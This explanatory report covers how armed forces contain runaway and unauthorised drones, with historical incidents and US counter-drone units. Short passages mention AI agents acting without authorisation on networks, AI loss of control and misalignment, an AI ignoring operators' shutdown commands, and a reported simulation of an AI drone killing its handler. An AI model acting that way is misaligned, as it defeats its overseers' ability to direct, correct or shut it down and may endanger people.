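# Government and military response to rogue autonomous systems: containment, counter-drone operations and the ethics of preemptive force

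## What is a rogue autonomous system, and why would the military respond to one?

A rogue autonomous system is a machine or AI agent that acts dangerously outside the control or authorisation of the people responsible for it. The machine may be a drone, an uncrewed boat or a ground robot. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out sequences of actions without a person approving each step. The problem is older than AI. In August 1956, American fighters fired rockets at a runaway target drone over southern California but failed to bring it down, and it later crashed in the desert.

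Often the owner regains control, or the machine comes down and people collect the pieces. Armed forces get involved when a machine is in the air near people or something valuable, and nobody within reach can turn it off. They have radars and crews on watch at all hours, and weapons that can bring an aircraft down. Quite often the machine is also over one of their own bases.

Newspapers use the phrase "rogue drone" in two largely unrelated senses. In Military Times' *US countered drone threat over ‘strategic’ installation* (2026), "rogue drones" are craft that intrude on American bases, usually because someone is flying them without permission. "Unauthorised drone" is a better name for these. The second sense is a machine that turns on its makers. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, covered the best-known such story, in which a US Air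 Force colonel reportedly described a simulation where an AI-controlled drone killed its own handler. An Air Force spokesperson then denied that the service had run any such simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment". Nearly all the evidence about how armed forces respond comes from drones that people sent or lost control of, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to an AI acting for itself.

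### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

A remotely piloted aircraft has a human pilot who is not on board. An automated machine follows fixed rules and, in the British usage reported by the trade site Army Technology, always produces a predictable outcome. The German V2 rocket of the Second World War corrected its own flight with a gyroscope and a few other instruments, and engineers today would call it automatic or automated. An autonomous machine has some choice about what to do. A research programme at the University of York defines the difference by decision-making capability and authority, which means that someone must also have allowed the machine to decide.

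The usual reference for weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can stop the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so a missile that steers itself onto a tank is semi-autonomous if a soldier picked that tank.

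The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurry in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack mission alone. But an operator must approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, so soldiers reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the American definition long before the current debate began. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that first appeared in February 2025, is at the autonomous end of the range and can reportedly find, select and strike targets without any radio contact.

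Other governments have defined autonomy differently. POST, the British parliament's science office, describes automation and autonomy as a spectrum of human supervision and notes that experts disagree about where particular systems belong on it. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons able to understand "higher-level intent". Watts told a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that this standard was very high and possibly unattainable. The ministry has since withdrawn the publication containing that definition.

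The distinction between piloted and autonomous drones doesn't help much when one is overhead. A drone looks the same on radar whether or not a pilot is steering it, and it may switch between the two modes in flight.

The American definition is also limited to weapons. The Department of Defense excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms from the directive, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into computers or a lost survey drone. The wording may change soon or may have changed already. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update, which ended in early September. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a hurried revision might cut testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in its *Defense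 Primer* (2026) that the existing policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

### Four ways a machine becomes a danger

**Malfunction or lost link.** A machine can break or lose its link, the radio connection to its operator. On 21 October 2026 an unarmed Norwegian military drone fell in the Polish village of Wydrza, probably after a lost link, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Płatowiec” wojsk NATO spadł na Podkarpaciu*. Such an incident is not an attack, and the owner is the responder's best source of help. It knows the machine's route and settings, wants the machine down safely, and is the obvious party to answer for any damage. But if the link is lost, the owner can't switch the machine off, and everyone depends on whatever behaviour the operator set in advance. A small drone may hover, land at once or fly home, though flying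 home requires a working GPS receiver and compass, according to *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, from the Croatian news digest Monitor.hr.

**Hijacking.** In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. By one account Iranian forces fed it false satellite-navigation signals, which is known as spoofing, though how the aircraft came down remains unclear. After a hijacking, the owner may be unable to shut the machine down. The hijacker bears most of the blame for what it does, although an owner who secured it badly may be held responsible for that. A hijacker who steers the machine at people is attacking them with someone else's property. Weapon designers can treat hijacking and malfunction together, as the Department of Defense does by defining "failure" to include coding errors, lost communications, spoofing and enemy cyber-attack. But anyone deciding whether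 to shoot needs to know which has happened, because the owner's account of where the machine is heading is very useful after a malfunction and nearly useless after a hijacking.

**An AI system can act outside its instructions** even when its hardware is sound, its communications link is up and no intruder is involved. AI agents have already acted without authorisation on real computer networks. Loss of control is the general term for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to failures of human oversight over autonomous, general-purpose AI that have unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

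Definitions differ on how bad things must be before the term applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews 130 works and finds that some definitions include failures of present-day systems, while others implicitly cover only far more advanced ones. It sorts scenarios by how much harm results and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm too small or too easily stopped to count as a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control is human extinction. The report also separates misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, from malfunction, though an emergency team would probably struggle to tell the two apart in the first hour.

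In these cases, whoever runs the computers can shut the AI system down as long as it stays on them. The company that built or deployed the system is the obvious party to hold responsible. It is much harder to say whether the system's actions can amount to an attack when no person ordered them.

A drone sent by an enemy is not rogue from the sender's point of view. This section includes it because the defenders cannot switch it off and often cannot find out who could. On 13 November 2026, about six drones appeared around RAF Lakenheath, a British base that the US Air Force uses, and American forces drove them away. Report's *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month* (2026), a news-agency summary of a Financial Times story, names Iran as the suspect, but Tehran denies involvement. On the same day, US forces intercepted two drones on their way to Bahrain, and Iran claimed to have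 targeted an American radar there, according to Shephard's *November land forces roundup* (2026). A strike that a state acknowledges is an attack by that state, but in the Lakenheath case the governments concerned would first have to establish who sent the drones and what they carried.

### From detection to recovery

All four can look identical at first, and responders have to begin before they know which one they face. US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the US homeland, describes the work of its counter-drone teams as "detect, track, identify and mitigate". The sequence also needs a decision between identifying the machine and stopping it, and a final step of recovering what is left.

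Reporter.gr's *Μαχητικά αεροσκάφη του ΝΑΤΟ κατέρριψαν ύποπτο ρωσικό drone πάνω από τη Ρουμανία* describes a case from Romania in August 2026. Radar picked up a drone as it crossed from Moldova, about 24 kilometres north of Galați. A Spanish F-18 on NATO air-policing duty found the target on its own radar, received permission to engage and shot it down at 05:01 local time. The debris seems to have landed in an uninhabited area between two villages. It was the fourth drone shot down over Romania in 2026. The order to fire came before anyone had publicly established whose drone it was. Afterwards, a NATO spokesman said that it appeared to be Russian and that inquiries were continuing, while the Romanian ministry did not specify where it came from.

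Detecting a drone does little good unless the military can also stop it. General Gregory Guillot, who heads Northern Command, told the US Senate in March 2026 that his forces could now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detected over military installations. A year earlier, almost every drone they detected got away. He also said that better sensors might explain part of the rise in reported intrusions. The count therefore depends on how well the military can detect drones, and the one-quarter figure leaves out an unknown number that went undetected.

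Militaries can mistake friendly drones for hostile ones and hostile drones for friendly ones. The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone* reports that in February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone over Texas that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Two years earlier, a drone killed American troops at the Tower 22 installation in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have taken it for one of their own returning to base. More caution about firing would have saved the border agency's drone but would not have protected the troops at Tower 22.

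An effector is any device the responders use to stop the machine, such as a jammer, net, gun, laser, missile or interceptor drone. An interceptor is a missile or drone that destroys or captures another aircraft in flight. Northern Command's teams, for example, carry Anvil, a self-guided drone that rams its target.

Recovering a drone is often how people learn what they were facing. Nobody retrieved the drones at Lakenheath, so British and American authorities cannot rule out that they carried weapons or spying equipment, according to UNN's *US forces repelled drones at a British air base* (2026). Owners also have reasons to reach a wreck first. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes how the remote crew of a large American drone glided it without power for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing in 2025. The likely cause was a damaged wire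 in the fuel system, and the Americans removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest where it lay, as Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper* adds.

### Whose job it is

The Reaper's owner handled the incident from start to finish. Others have little to do when the owner can still steer the machine, or can reach it after it lands without harming anyone. A harmless crash in another country still involves several authorities. At Wydrza, the Polish military police secured the site, the military section of a prosecutor's office in Rzeszów took the case, and the wreck was to be returned to the allied forces after an inspection.

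Police matter most when someone on the ground is controlling the drone, because finding that person ends the flight and allows a prosecution. Civil aviation authorities keep other aircraft out of the way and punish operators. In the United States, flying in restricted airspace can bring a fine of more than $100,000, criminal charges and prison. One incident can fall under several sets of rules. In February 2026, a US Navy base in Washington state disabled an unauthorised drone, then learned that the pilot was a reservist on temporary duty who was flying his own craft during a break. According to SlashGear's *Navy Base Shoots Down Unauthorized Drone*, such breaches can bring charges under military law, and the aviation regulator can also impose civil penalties.

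A case moves to the armed forces when the machine may be armed, comes from abroad or threatens a military site, or when there is no time to wait for the operator to turn up. The armed forces have fighters ready at any hour, radar covering whole frontiers and people who train to use force within minutes. Police forces lack such aircraft and radar, and few could bring down a large drone. But over their own country, the armed forces share the airspace with other users. After the Texas shooting, the Pentagon, the border agency and the aviation regulator jointly promised better communication, and Democrats in Congress blamed poor coordination and a lack of training for the operators.

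No such division of labour exists yet for an AI agent on a network. The company that runs the agent is the natural first responder, much as a drone's owner is, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Every day, armed forces now face drones that people have sent. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Poland's deputy defence minister said a Russian drone entered Polish airspace on 23 November 2026, two days after Finland and Moldova reported suspected incursions. Governments are also building more of these machines, and each one can break or fall into the wrong hands. On 30 September the US defence secretary announced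 an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply robotic and autonomous systems to the whole American military.

No AI is yet known to have carried out a physical attack on its own initiative. The V2U is technically the closest case because it reportedly picks its own targets, but Russian forces launch it to do that. Armed forces know about machines that attack without anyone's orders only from exercises and scenarios.

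## What has happened when armed forces tried to stop runaway machines?

Armed forces have tried to stop runaway machines since at least the 1950s, and in the best-known cases the machine was usually their own. AI is not the reported cause in any of the cases below. The reported causes are radio failures, broken parts and program errors, and some cases have no public explanation.

### The Battle of Palmdale, 1956

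The runaway target drone of August 1956 was a Grumman F6F-5K Hellcat, a radio-controlled version of a Second World War propeller fighter. The US Navy used it as a target for missile tests and had painted it bright red to make it easy to see. It took off from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, at 11:34 a.m. on 16 August and headed out over the Pacific. Then it stopped responding to its controllers and turned back towards Los Angeles. Experts thought that either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2005 retrospective *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

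The Navy asked for help from Oxnard Air Force Base, five miles away, which sent up two F-89D Scorpion jets, each with a pilot and a radar observer. A Scorpion carried 104 unguided rockets in pods on its wingtips and had no cannon. The runaway was a single small aeroplane, but the Air Force intended the rockets for formations of Soviet bombers, where a crew could fire many at once and expect some to hit.

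The fullest account of the chase is *The Battle of Palmdale* by the X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who track down old aircraft wrecks and went looking for this one in 1997. The jets caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet, north-east of Los Angeles. The drone crossed the city, then circled over the town of Santa Paula while the crews waited for it to reach open country.

The jets' fire-control system could launch the rockets automatically, with one mode for level flight and another for turns. The drone was turning almost constantly, so the crews chose the turning mode. They attacked several times, but the rockets didn't fire because of a design fault that was identified later. Meanwhile the drone flew towards emptier land, then turned back towards Los Angeles. The crews abandoned the automatic system and decided to aim by eye, but the Air Force had removed the jets' gun sights a month earlier.

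Each jet made three passes. Near Castaic, in the mountains, the first crew missed completely and the second crew's rockets passed just below the drone. Both crews missed again near Newhall. They fired the last of their 208 rockets as the drone headed north towards Palmdale, and those missed too.

The rockets came down on brushland, an oilfield and a town. One bounced across Placerita Canyon and started a string of fires. Another fire burned to within 100 yards of an explosives plant before crews stopped it, according to *208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane*, a front-page newspaper report of the time. In Palmdale, a piece of shrapnel came through Edna Carlson's front window while she was at home with her six-year-old son, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and landed in a cupboard. A rocket hit the road in front of a car carrying a 17-year-old driver and his mother, burst a tyre and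 left 15 holes in the bodywork. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents.

The fires burned about 1,000 acres and occupied 500 firefighters for two days, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. The acreage is uncertain. Estimates for the three main fires on the first evening, when the largest was still burning, add up to between 425 and 475 acres, and the X-Hunters' later figures for them add up to about 600. If the 1,000-acre total is right, it must include many smaller fires.

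The drone eventually ran out of fuel, cut three power lines and broke up in the desert about eight miles east of Palmdale's airport. The rockets did nearly all the damage, and in hindsight they were unnecessary. The crews couldn't have known that, since the drone had twice turned towards Los Angeles and nobody could predict where it would run out of fuel. The last salvo is harder to defend, because by then the drone was heading away from Los Angeles with a town ahead of it.

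### Lost drones with a fighter on call

Later crews had guided missiles but didn't always need them. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter was programmed to fly back to base by itself, but a software fault prevented it from doing so (FlightGlobal, 2010), and it strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington.

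Admiral James Winnefeld, then the head of Northern Command, was watching from an operations centre. He told reporters that his staff could let the helicopter fly over the capital region, hope it would run out of fuel over a farmer's field, or shoot it down, preferably away from people, according to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*. Fighters were about to take off when the Navy's operators switched to a second ground control station and regained control of the helicopter, some 20 minutes after losing it.

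The incident was less dramatic than the CBS headline suggested. According to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), the helicopter stayed at least 40 miles from the capital, and Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to shooting it down. CBS News reported separately that the Navy had told the aviation regulator whose aircraft it was, so nobody had to work out whether it was an attack.

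On 13 September 2009, American operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over northern Afghanistan, and the drone kept flying towards the border with Tajikistan. *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a short public statement by the U.S. Air Force, mentions only "proactive measures" by a crewed aircraft to bring it down.

Leaked Pentagon documents gave more details a year later. After the operators tried repeatedly to regain control, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter as a last resort, and its missile knocked out the Reaper's engine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). At the last minute, the ground controller regained the link and deliberately steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian harm. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reported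 that the Air Force did not know why its operators had lost control.

The Reaper case is unusual because both methods worked on the same aircraft. The missile kept an armed drone from entering another country, and the restored link let a person choose where it hit the ground. The shot was also easy to approve because the drone was nearing the border and few people were below.

On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own drones over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostyantynivka, about 20 kilometres from the front line, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The drone was an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth aircraft that had been in development for ten years.

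The British defence ministry judged it "likely" that Russia had lost control of the drone and decided to destroy it, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. Kostina and Kizilov (2024), in *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone*, report the same assessment with more certainty, writing that Russia "simply lost control" of its aircraft. "Likely" is the safer reading, since Britain supports Ukraine and has no access to the Russian control room.

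Russia's downing of its own S-70 drone did not keep the aircraft out of Ukrainian hands, if that was the aim. The outer wing and engine landed mostly intact, and Ukrainian forces claimed the wreckage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*. Russia then reportedly fired a ballistic missile at the crash site, according to The Independent. The falling debris damaged several houses but hurt nobody, a local official said in Hromadske's *Ukrainian troops shoot down a Russian plane*. The same official said Ukrainian forces had shot the aircraft down, which shows how hard it was for people on the ground to tell who had fired.

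### Zagreb, 2022, and the stray drones of 2026

On the night of 10 March 2022, a Tu-141 drone flew out of Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in a park in Zagreb without anyone firing at it. The Soviet-era reconnaissance drone weighs six tons, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

The drone was in Romanian airspace for under three minutes, and the country's defence ministry said its speed, its low altitude, the terrain and the weather had prevented further identification, according to N1's *Romanian defence ministry issues press release regarding drone crash in Zagreb* (2022). Hungary's air defences then tracked it until it left Hungarian airspace. It entered Croatia at 22:57 and crashed at 23:04, flying at 700 kilometres an hour, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Banožić and Admiral Hranj on the crash of an unmanned military-type* (2022).

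Allowing for the time difference, the drone spent about 41 minutes over NATO territory, including about 31 over Hungary. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković said in a Croatian Government statement that nobody had notified Croatia before the drone arrived. A call from Budapest could have given the Croatians half an hour to prepare instead of the seven minutes they had.

The explosion injured nobody but damaged 96 vehicles, at an estimated cost of $86,000. NATO's secretary general said five days later that the drone had not been armed. In April, Croatian investigators concluded that it had been carrying explosives, according to RFE/RL's *Drone That Crashed Last Month In Zagreb Was Carrying Explosives, Investigators Say*. They identified an aerial bomb with an unconventional filling and found that the drone's parachute had failed, Gulf Daily News reported. They also suspected a fault in the drone's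 automatic landing system.

The investigators could not say who had sent the drone. Russia and Ukraine each denied launching it and blamed the other. Specialists with the wreckage in front of them needed a month to establish that it carried a bomb, so an officer watching a radar screen had no chance of doing so in seven minutes. Shooting it down over Zagreb might also have dropped the bomb on a busier street. The Hungarian countryside was probably the best place to bring it down, and Hungary had the most time to do it.

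Responses to the stray drones of 2026 have varied. Nobody fired at the Norwegian drone that fell at Wydrza, but a NATO fighter shot down the one that crossed into Romania in August. NATO aircraft had also shot down drones over Poland in September 2025. Governments on NATO's eastern edge are more willing to fire than they were on the night of the Zagreb crash.

The November reports from Finland, Moldova and Poland are harder to classify because they don't show whether the drones strayed across the border or someone sent them across on purpose.

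### The gun at Lohatla

A malfunctioning gun on the ground may leave no time for a decision, whereas a drone in flight usually leaves at least a few minutes. On 12 October 2007 the South African army was training at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, with eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns in a row, 20 metres apart. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired between 15 and 20 rounds along the line in less than a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

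Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes an officer trying to stop a "computerised" gun as it fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The crews had set the guns to manual that day, although the first press accounts made it sound as if a machine had gone rogue. In manual mode, soldiers aim the barrels and clamp them in place, and the computerised safety limits of the electric mode don't apply.

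A board of inquiry found that a connection to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed with their finding that nobody had been negligent. He argued that the end-stops, which prevent a gun from turning too far, could not have been in place.

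Engelbrecht also gives a different count, of eight shells in two seconds. On either count, the gun fired too fast for anyone to intervene. Only precautions taken before the crew resumed firing, such as an end-stop, an inspection of the pins or a warning from the manufacturer, might have saved those soldiers.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Warning time | Who responded | What they tried | Harm from the machine | Harm from the response |
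|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmdale, 1956 | Radio failure | Not precisely known; the chase crossed several towns | Two US Air Force jets | 208 unguided rockets, all of which missed | Three power lines cut | Large brush fires, damaged homes and a car; no injuries |
| Lohatla gun, 2007 | Broken part in the turning mechanism | Two seconds at most | Nobody had time | Nothing | 9 dead, 15 injured | None |
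| Reaper, 2009 | Loss of control, cause unknown | Not public | Its operators and a US F-15E | Regaining the link, then a missile, then a deliberate crash | None reported | None reported |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Lost link and a software fault | About 20 minutes | Its operators, with fighters about to launch | A second ground control station | None | None |
| Tu-141, Zagreb, 2022 | Parachute failure, suspected landing-system fault; sender unknown | About 41 minutes over NATO territory, 7 of them over Croatia | Romanian, Hungarian, Croatian and NATO air surveillance | Tracking only | 96 vehicles damaged | None |
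| S-70, 2024 | Probably loss of control | Not public | A Russian fighter | A short-range missile | None reported | Several houses damaged |
| Romania, August 2026 | Unclear; the drone appeared to be Russian | Not public | A Spanish F-18 on NATO duty | Shooting it down | None reported | None reported; debris apparently fell on empty land |
| Wydrza, October 2026 | Probably a lost link | Not public | Polish military police and prosecutors | Securing the wreck | None | None |

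The owner's operators look like the best first resort. They ended the Fire Scout incident without any damage and chose where the Reaper crashed. But these are just two cases, and in both the operators needed only a working connection. They could not have done the same if a hijacker had locked them out or an AI had ignored their commands.

Shooting has become more reliable since 1956. The Reaper, the S-70 and the drone over Romania were all shot down, whereas two jets with 208 rockets could not stop the Hellcat. But the wreckage still falls, and the danger to people depends mostly on whether they are underneath. The Reaper hit a mountain, while pieces of the S-70 hit houses. Holding fire has no better record as a general rule. It would have spared Palmdale from the rockets, but in Zagreb it left people's safety to luck.

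None of these aircraft is known to have been evading its pursuers. Even the Hellcat's aimless turns led the crews to use the firing mode that didn't work. A machine that manoeuvred on purpose would presumably be harder to hit, but these cases don't show how much harder.

These incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how often things go wrong, because people remember them for being dramatic or embarrassing. Rockets hit houses in Palmdale, bystanders filmed the S-70 falling, and most of what the public knows about the Reaper comes from a leak. Incidents that end quietly rarely make the news. Aircraft of all kinds entered Washington's restricted airspace about twice a day between the attacks of September 2001 and 2010, according to CBS News, but hardly any of those flights became widely known.

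Some serious failures also stay hidden. The earlier pin failure on a gun like the one at Lohatla became known only because nine people died in South Africa. Even the full report on their deaths was slow to appear. A later defence minister confirmed that it was complete, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* carried a demand that she publish it.

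## How do armed forces organise units that respond to drones at short notice?

In most of the cases from Palmdale to Zagreb, the responders were whoever was on duty nearby. Fighter crews on alert still respond when the aircraft is large enough for them to find. In written testimony to the Senate, General Gregory M. Guillot (2026) counted 77 take-offs in 2025 to deal with unauthorised aircraft around Washington and in temporarily restricted airspace. Fighters already in the air left their patrols to do the same another 136 times.

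Fighter jets are poorly suited to stopping a drone that fits in a rucksack and may be gone in minutes, so armed forces have built separate units to counter small drones. Some bases keep a permanent defence, while others call in a team that flies out with its equipment. Ukraine spreads small crews across the country. In peacetime, the police often take the lead, with the armed forces supporting them.

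### Crews who stay on the base

A permanent defence should react fastest, because its people and equipment are already in place. At American air bases in Europe and Africa, the crews come from the squadrons that support flying and from the Security Forces, who guard the bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *USAFE-AFAFRICA Expands Layered Defenses Against Growing UAS Threat*. (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft systems, the military's term for drones and their controls.) Sensors detect and track an object, then the crew classifies it and chooses a countermeasure, such as a laser or a guided rocket with a range of six kilometres. The crews train continuously and work with the host country's police, who can look for a pilot outside the base.

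Protection is less consistent at bases inside the United States. The army, navy and air force each remain responsible for defending their own bases. In early 2025 the military had permission to stop small drones at only about half of its domestic bases, according to Defense Daily's *Guillot Wants Authorization To Defeat Drones At All U.S. Military Installations*. The year before, the military recorded more than 350 drone detections over 100 installations.

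The Pentagon has since bought a mixture of simple and expensive equipment for these bases. It spent $6.1 million on 210 rifle sights for shooting at small drones and one jamming system, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). In October, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the Pentagon had also chosen four lasers and high-power microwave weapons, which will be the first of their programme at American bases.

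The crews' record-keeping is more primitive. Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations is building drone-tracking software for the Air Force, told Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, that American officers and sergeants on recent deployments had logged each sighting in a spreadsheet, then turned the list into a slide for their commander every day. The Air Force's transport command used to send its data to an outside agency and wait two months for an analysis that was out of date when it arrived. Siskind has a commercial interest in criticising the old method, but the Air Force did agree to spend up to $2 million more on her product.

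Poor records make it hard to notice that the same drone, or the same pilot, has visited several bases. According to Siskind, Guillot said that incursions happen once or twice a day across American installations, so a crew that treats every flight as a separate event could miss many repeat visits.

### The team that flies in

US bases with little ability to detect or stop drones can ask Northern Command for a "fly-away kit" and people to operate it, according to a defence official quoted by Air University, the US Air Force's college system. Until 2025 the command could only give advice and help a base borrow equipment.

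The process of sending the team to a base starts with a meeting. Ingle's *Desert Peak tests fly-away kit authorization, deployment processes* describes a rehearsal at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona in spring 2025. An Army group flew drones over the base to simulate a complex incursion. Northern Command then called a conference with the base's leaders and security force, who worked through a formal request for help. The participants also simulated getting legal authority to act and coordinating with the aviation regulator so that stopping a drone would not endanger other aircraft.

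Once the request is approved, the team loads its equipment onto a C-130 transport aircraft at Peterson Space Force Base in Colorado. It aims to respond within 24 hours, according to The War Zone's *New Quick Reaction Force Will Counter Military Base Drone Incursions*. The team sets up the equipment on arrival but needs the regulator's permission to operate it. It then works for the base commander, who holds the authority to act, and packs up when the incursions stop.

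The kit comes from Anduril. It has a trailer with radar and thermal cameras, a wide-area infrared sensor, a device that detects and jams radio signals, and the Anvil interceptors. Software called Lattice connects them.

The team drew on several services and had very little experience of drones, according to Northern Command's own account (Ingle, 2025, *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification*), although Military Times described it as 11 soldiers in an Army unit. An Air Force officer from the nuclear missile force led the team on the ground, and one of its shift leaders had spent most of his career loading aircraft. The programme manager, an Army air defender, said the operators had first seen the system only 30 days earlier. They learned to set it up, use it and take it down at an exercise in Florida in September 2025.

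### What the team has achieved

The team's main test was at Minot, a bomber and nuclear missile base in North Dakota, from 21 to 27 October 2025. The team worked in cold, wind and rain. Northern Command announced the team's certification on 6 November, crediting it with "successfully engaging more than 100 targets of interest" over several days. Military Times reported this as stopping more than 100 targets.

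"Engaging" is the vaguer word, and could include jamming a drone without bringing it down. More importantly, the announcement doesn't give the number of drones that got through, which Northern Command probably knows because the organisers of an exercise launch the drones themselves. Without that number, "more than 100" shows that 11 newcomers could operate the kit for a week, but not how well it protects a base.

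Planners also used the week to help Minot update its 2019 drone-defence plan to include the kit. This may save more time in a real incident than ramming drones does, because the base won't have to start its paperwork after a drone has arrived.

The first real success came around 28 February 2026, when the United States began its military campaign against Iran. Guillot told the Senate that in the campaign's "early hours" a deployed kit had detected and defeated small drones over a "strategic" American installation. DefenseScoop's *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* (2026) noted that "strategic" sometimes refers to nuclear forces. Northern Command would not name the base, and Guillot did not say how many drones were involved.

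DefenseScoop's *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base* (2026) reported that there had been several incursions and that the team had jammed the drones. The command had not established any hostile intent, and it declined to say whether it had recovered a drone. "Defeated" may therefore mean only that the drones left or came down somewhere. The incident is also a poor test of the 24-hour response, because if the kit worked in the first hours of the campaign, it was presumably already at the base.

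Guillot's estimate that American forces now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect is for military installations in general. Only one kit was in service at the time, so the team can't have contributed much to the improvement on the year before. However, Guillot told the House that the kit was "operating very effectively", according to Defense Daily's *USNORTHCOM Chief Lauds Counter-Drone Flyaway Kit*.

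Guillot said a fly-away team would not help against a surprise attack like the one in June 2025, when Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases and destroyed several aircraft. In that situation, he said, a base has to rely on its own defences. The team would be useful if more drones kept coming afterwards. It also suits the kind of incursion that led to its creation, such as the flights over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in 2023.

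The other limit is the number of teams, since each can be in only one place at a time. Northern Command counted about 420 reported incursions in the year to September 2025, up from about 230 the year before. It planned to have three teams, one each on the east coast, on the west coast and in Alaska, and had two more kits on order in March 2026.

### Task Force 401

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon created in August 2025, is responsible for much of the American counter-drone effort. It buys equipment, sets common standards, clarifies the rules and oversees the military's counter-drone school in Oklahoma, but it does not respond to drones itself.

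The Army leads the task force, which reports to the Pentagon's second-in-command. It replaced an older counter-drone office and has more control over spending. Its director can approve up to $50 million for each counter-drone project and decides whether to adopt equipment that one service has developed for itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*. Brigadier General Matt Ross was still the director in November 2026.

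Base commanders needed clearer rules. The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026), from the Pentagon's internal watchdog, identified more than 20 documents on the use of counter-drone equipment in the United States, most of them secret. Inspectors visited 10 installations that had experienced incursions and found that some requirements contradicted one another, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DoD watchdog finds gaps in C-UAS capabilities at covered facilities*. Wargames by the Army's former counter-drone office and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had also revealed a jumble of policies, Military Times reported.

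The task force had started to organise the department's policies before the watchdog published its findings in January. The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations* (2025) announced a single document that consolidated them. On 24 February the watchdog closed the first of its recommendations, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*. But commanders still have to read the new guidance, train people and plan around it. In April the watchdog announced an evaluation of how the services were implementing the task force's policy.

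The task force reported just over $30 million in rapid purchases during its first six months. Before the summer it had committed more than $600 million, according to the Department of War's *Joint Task Force Commits Over $600 Million to Procure New Counter-UAS Capability*. Of this, $350 million was for forces involved in the Iran campaign, $158 million for important defence sites at home and $100 million for the football World Cup.

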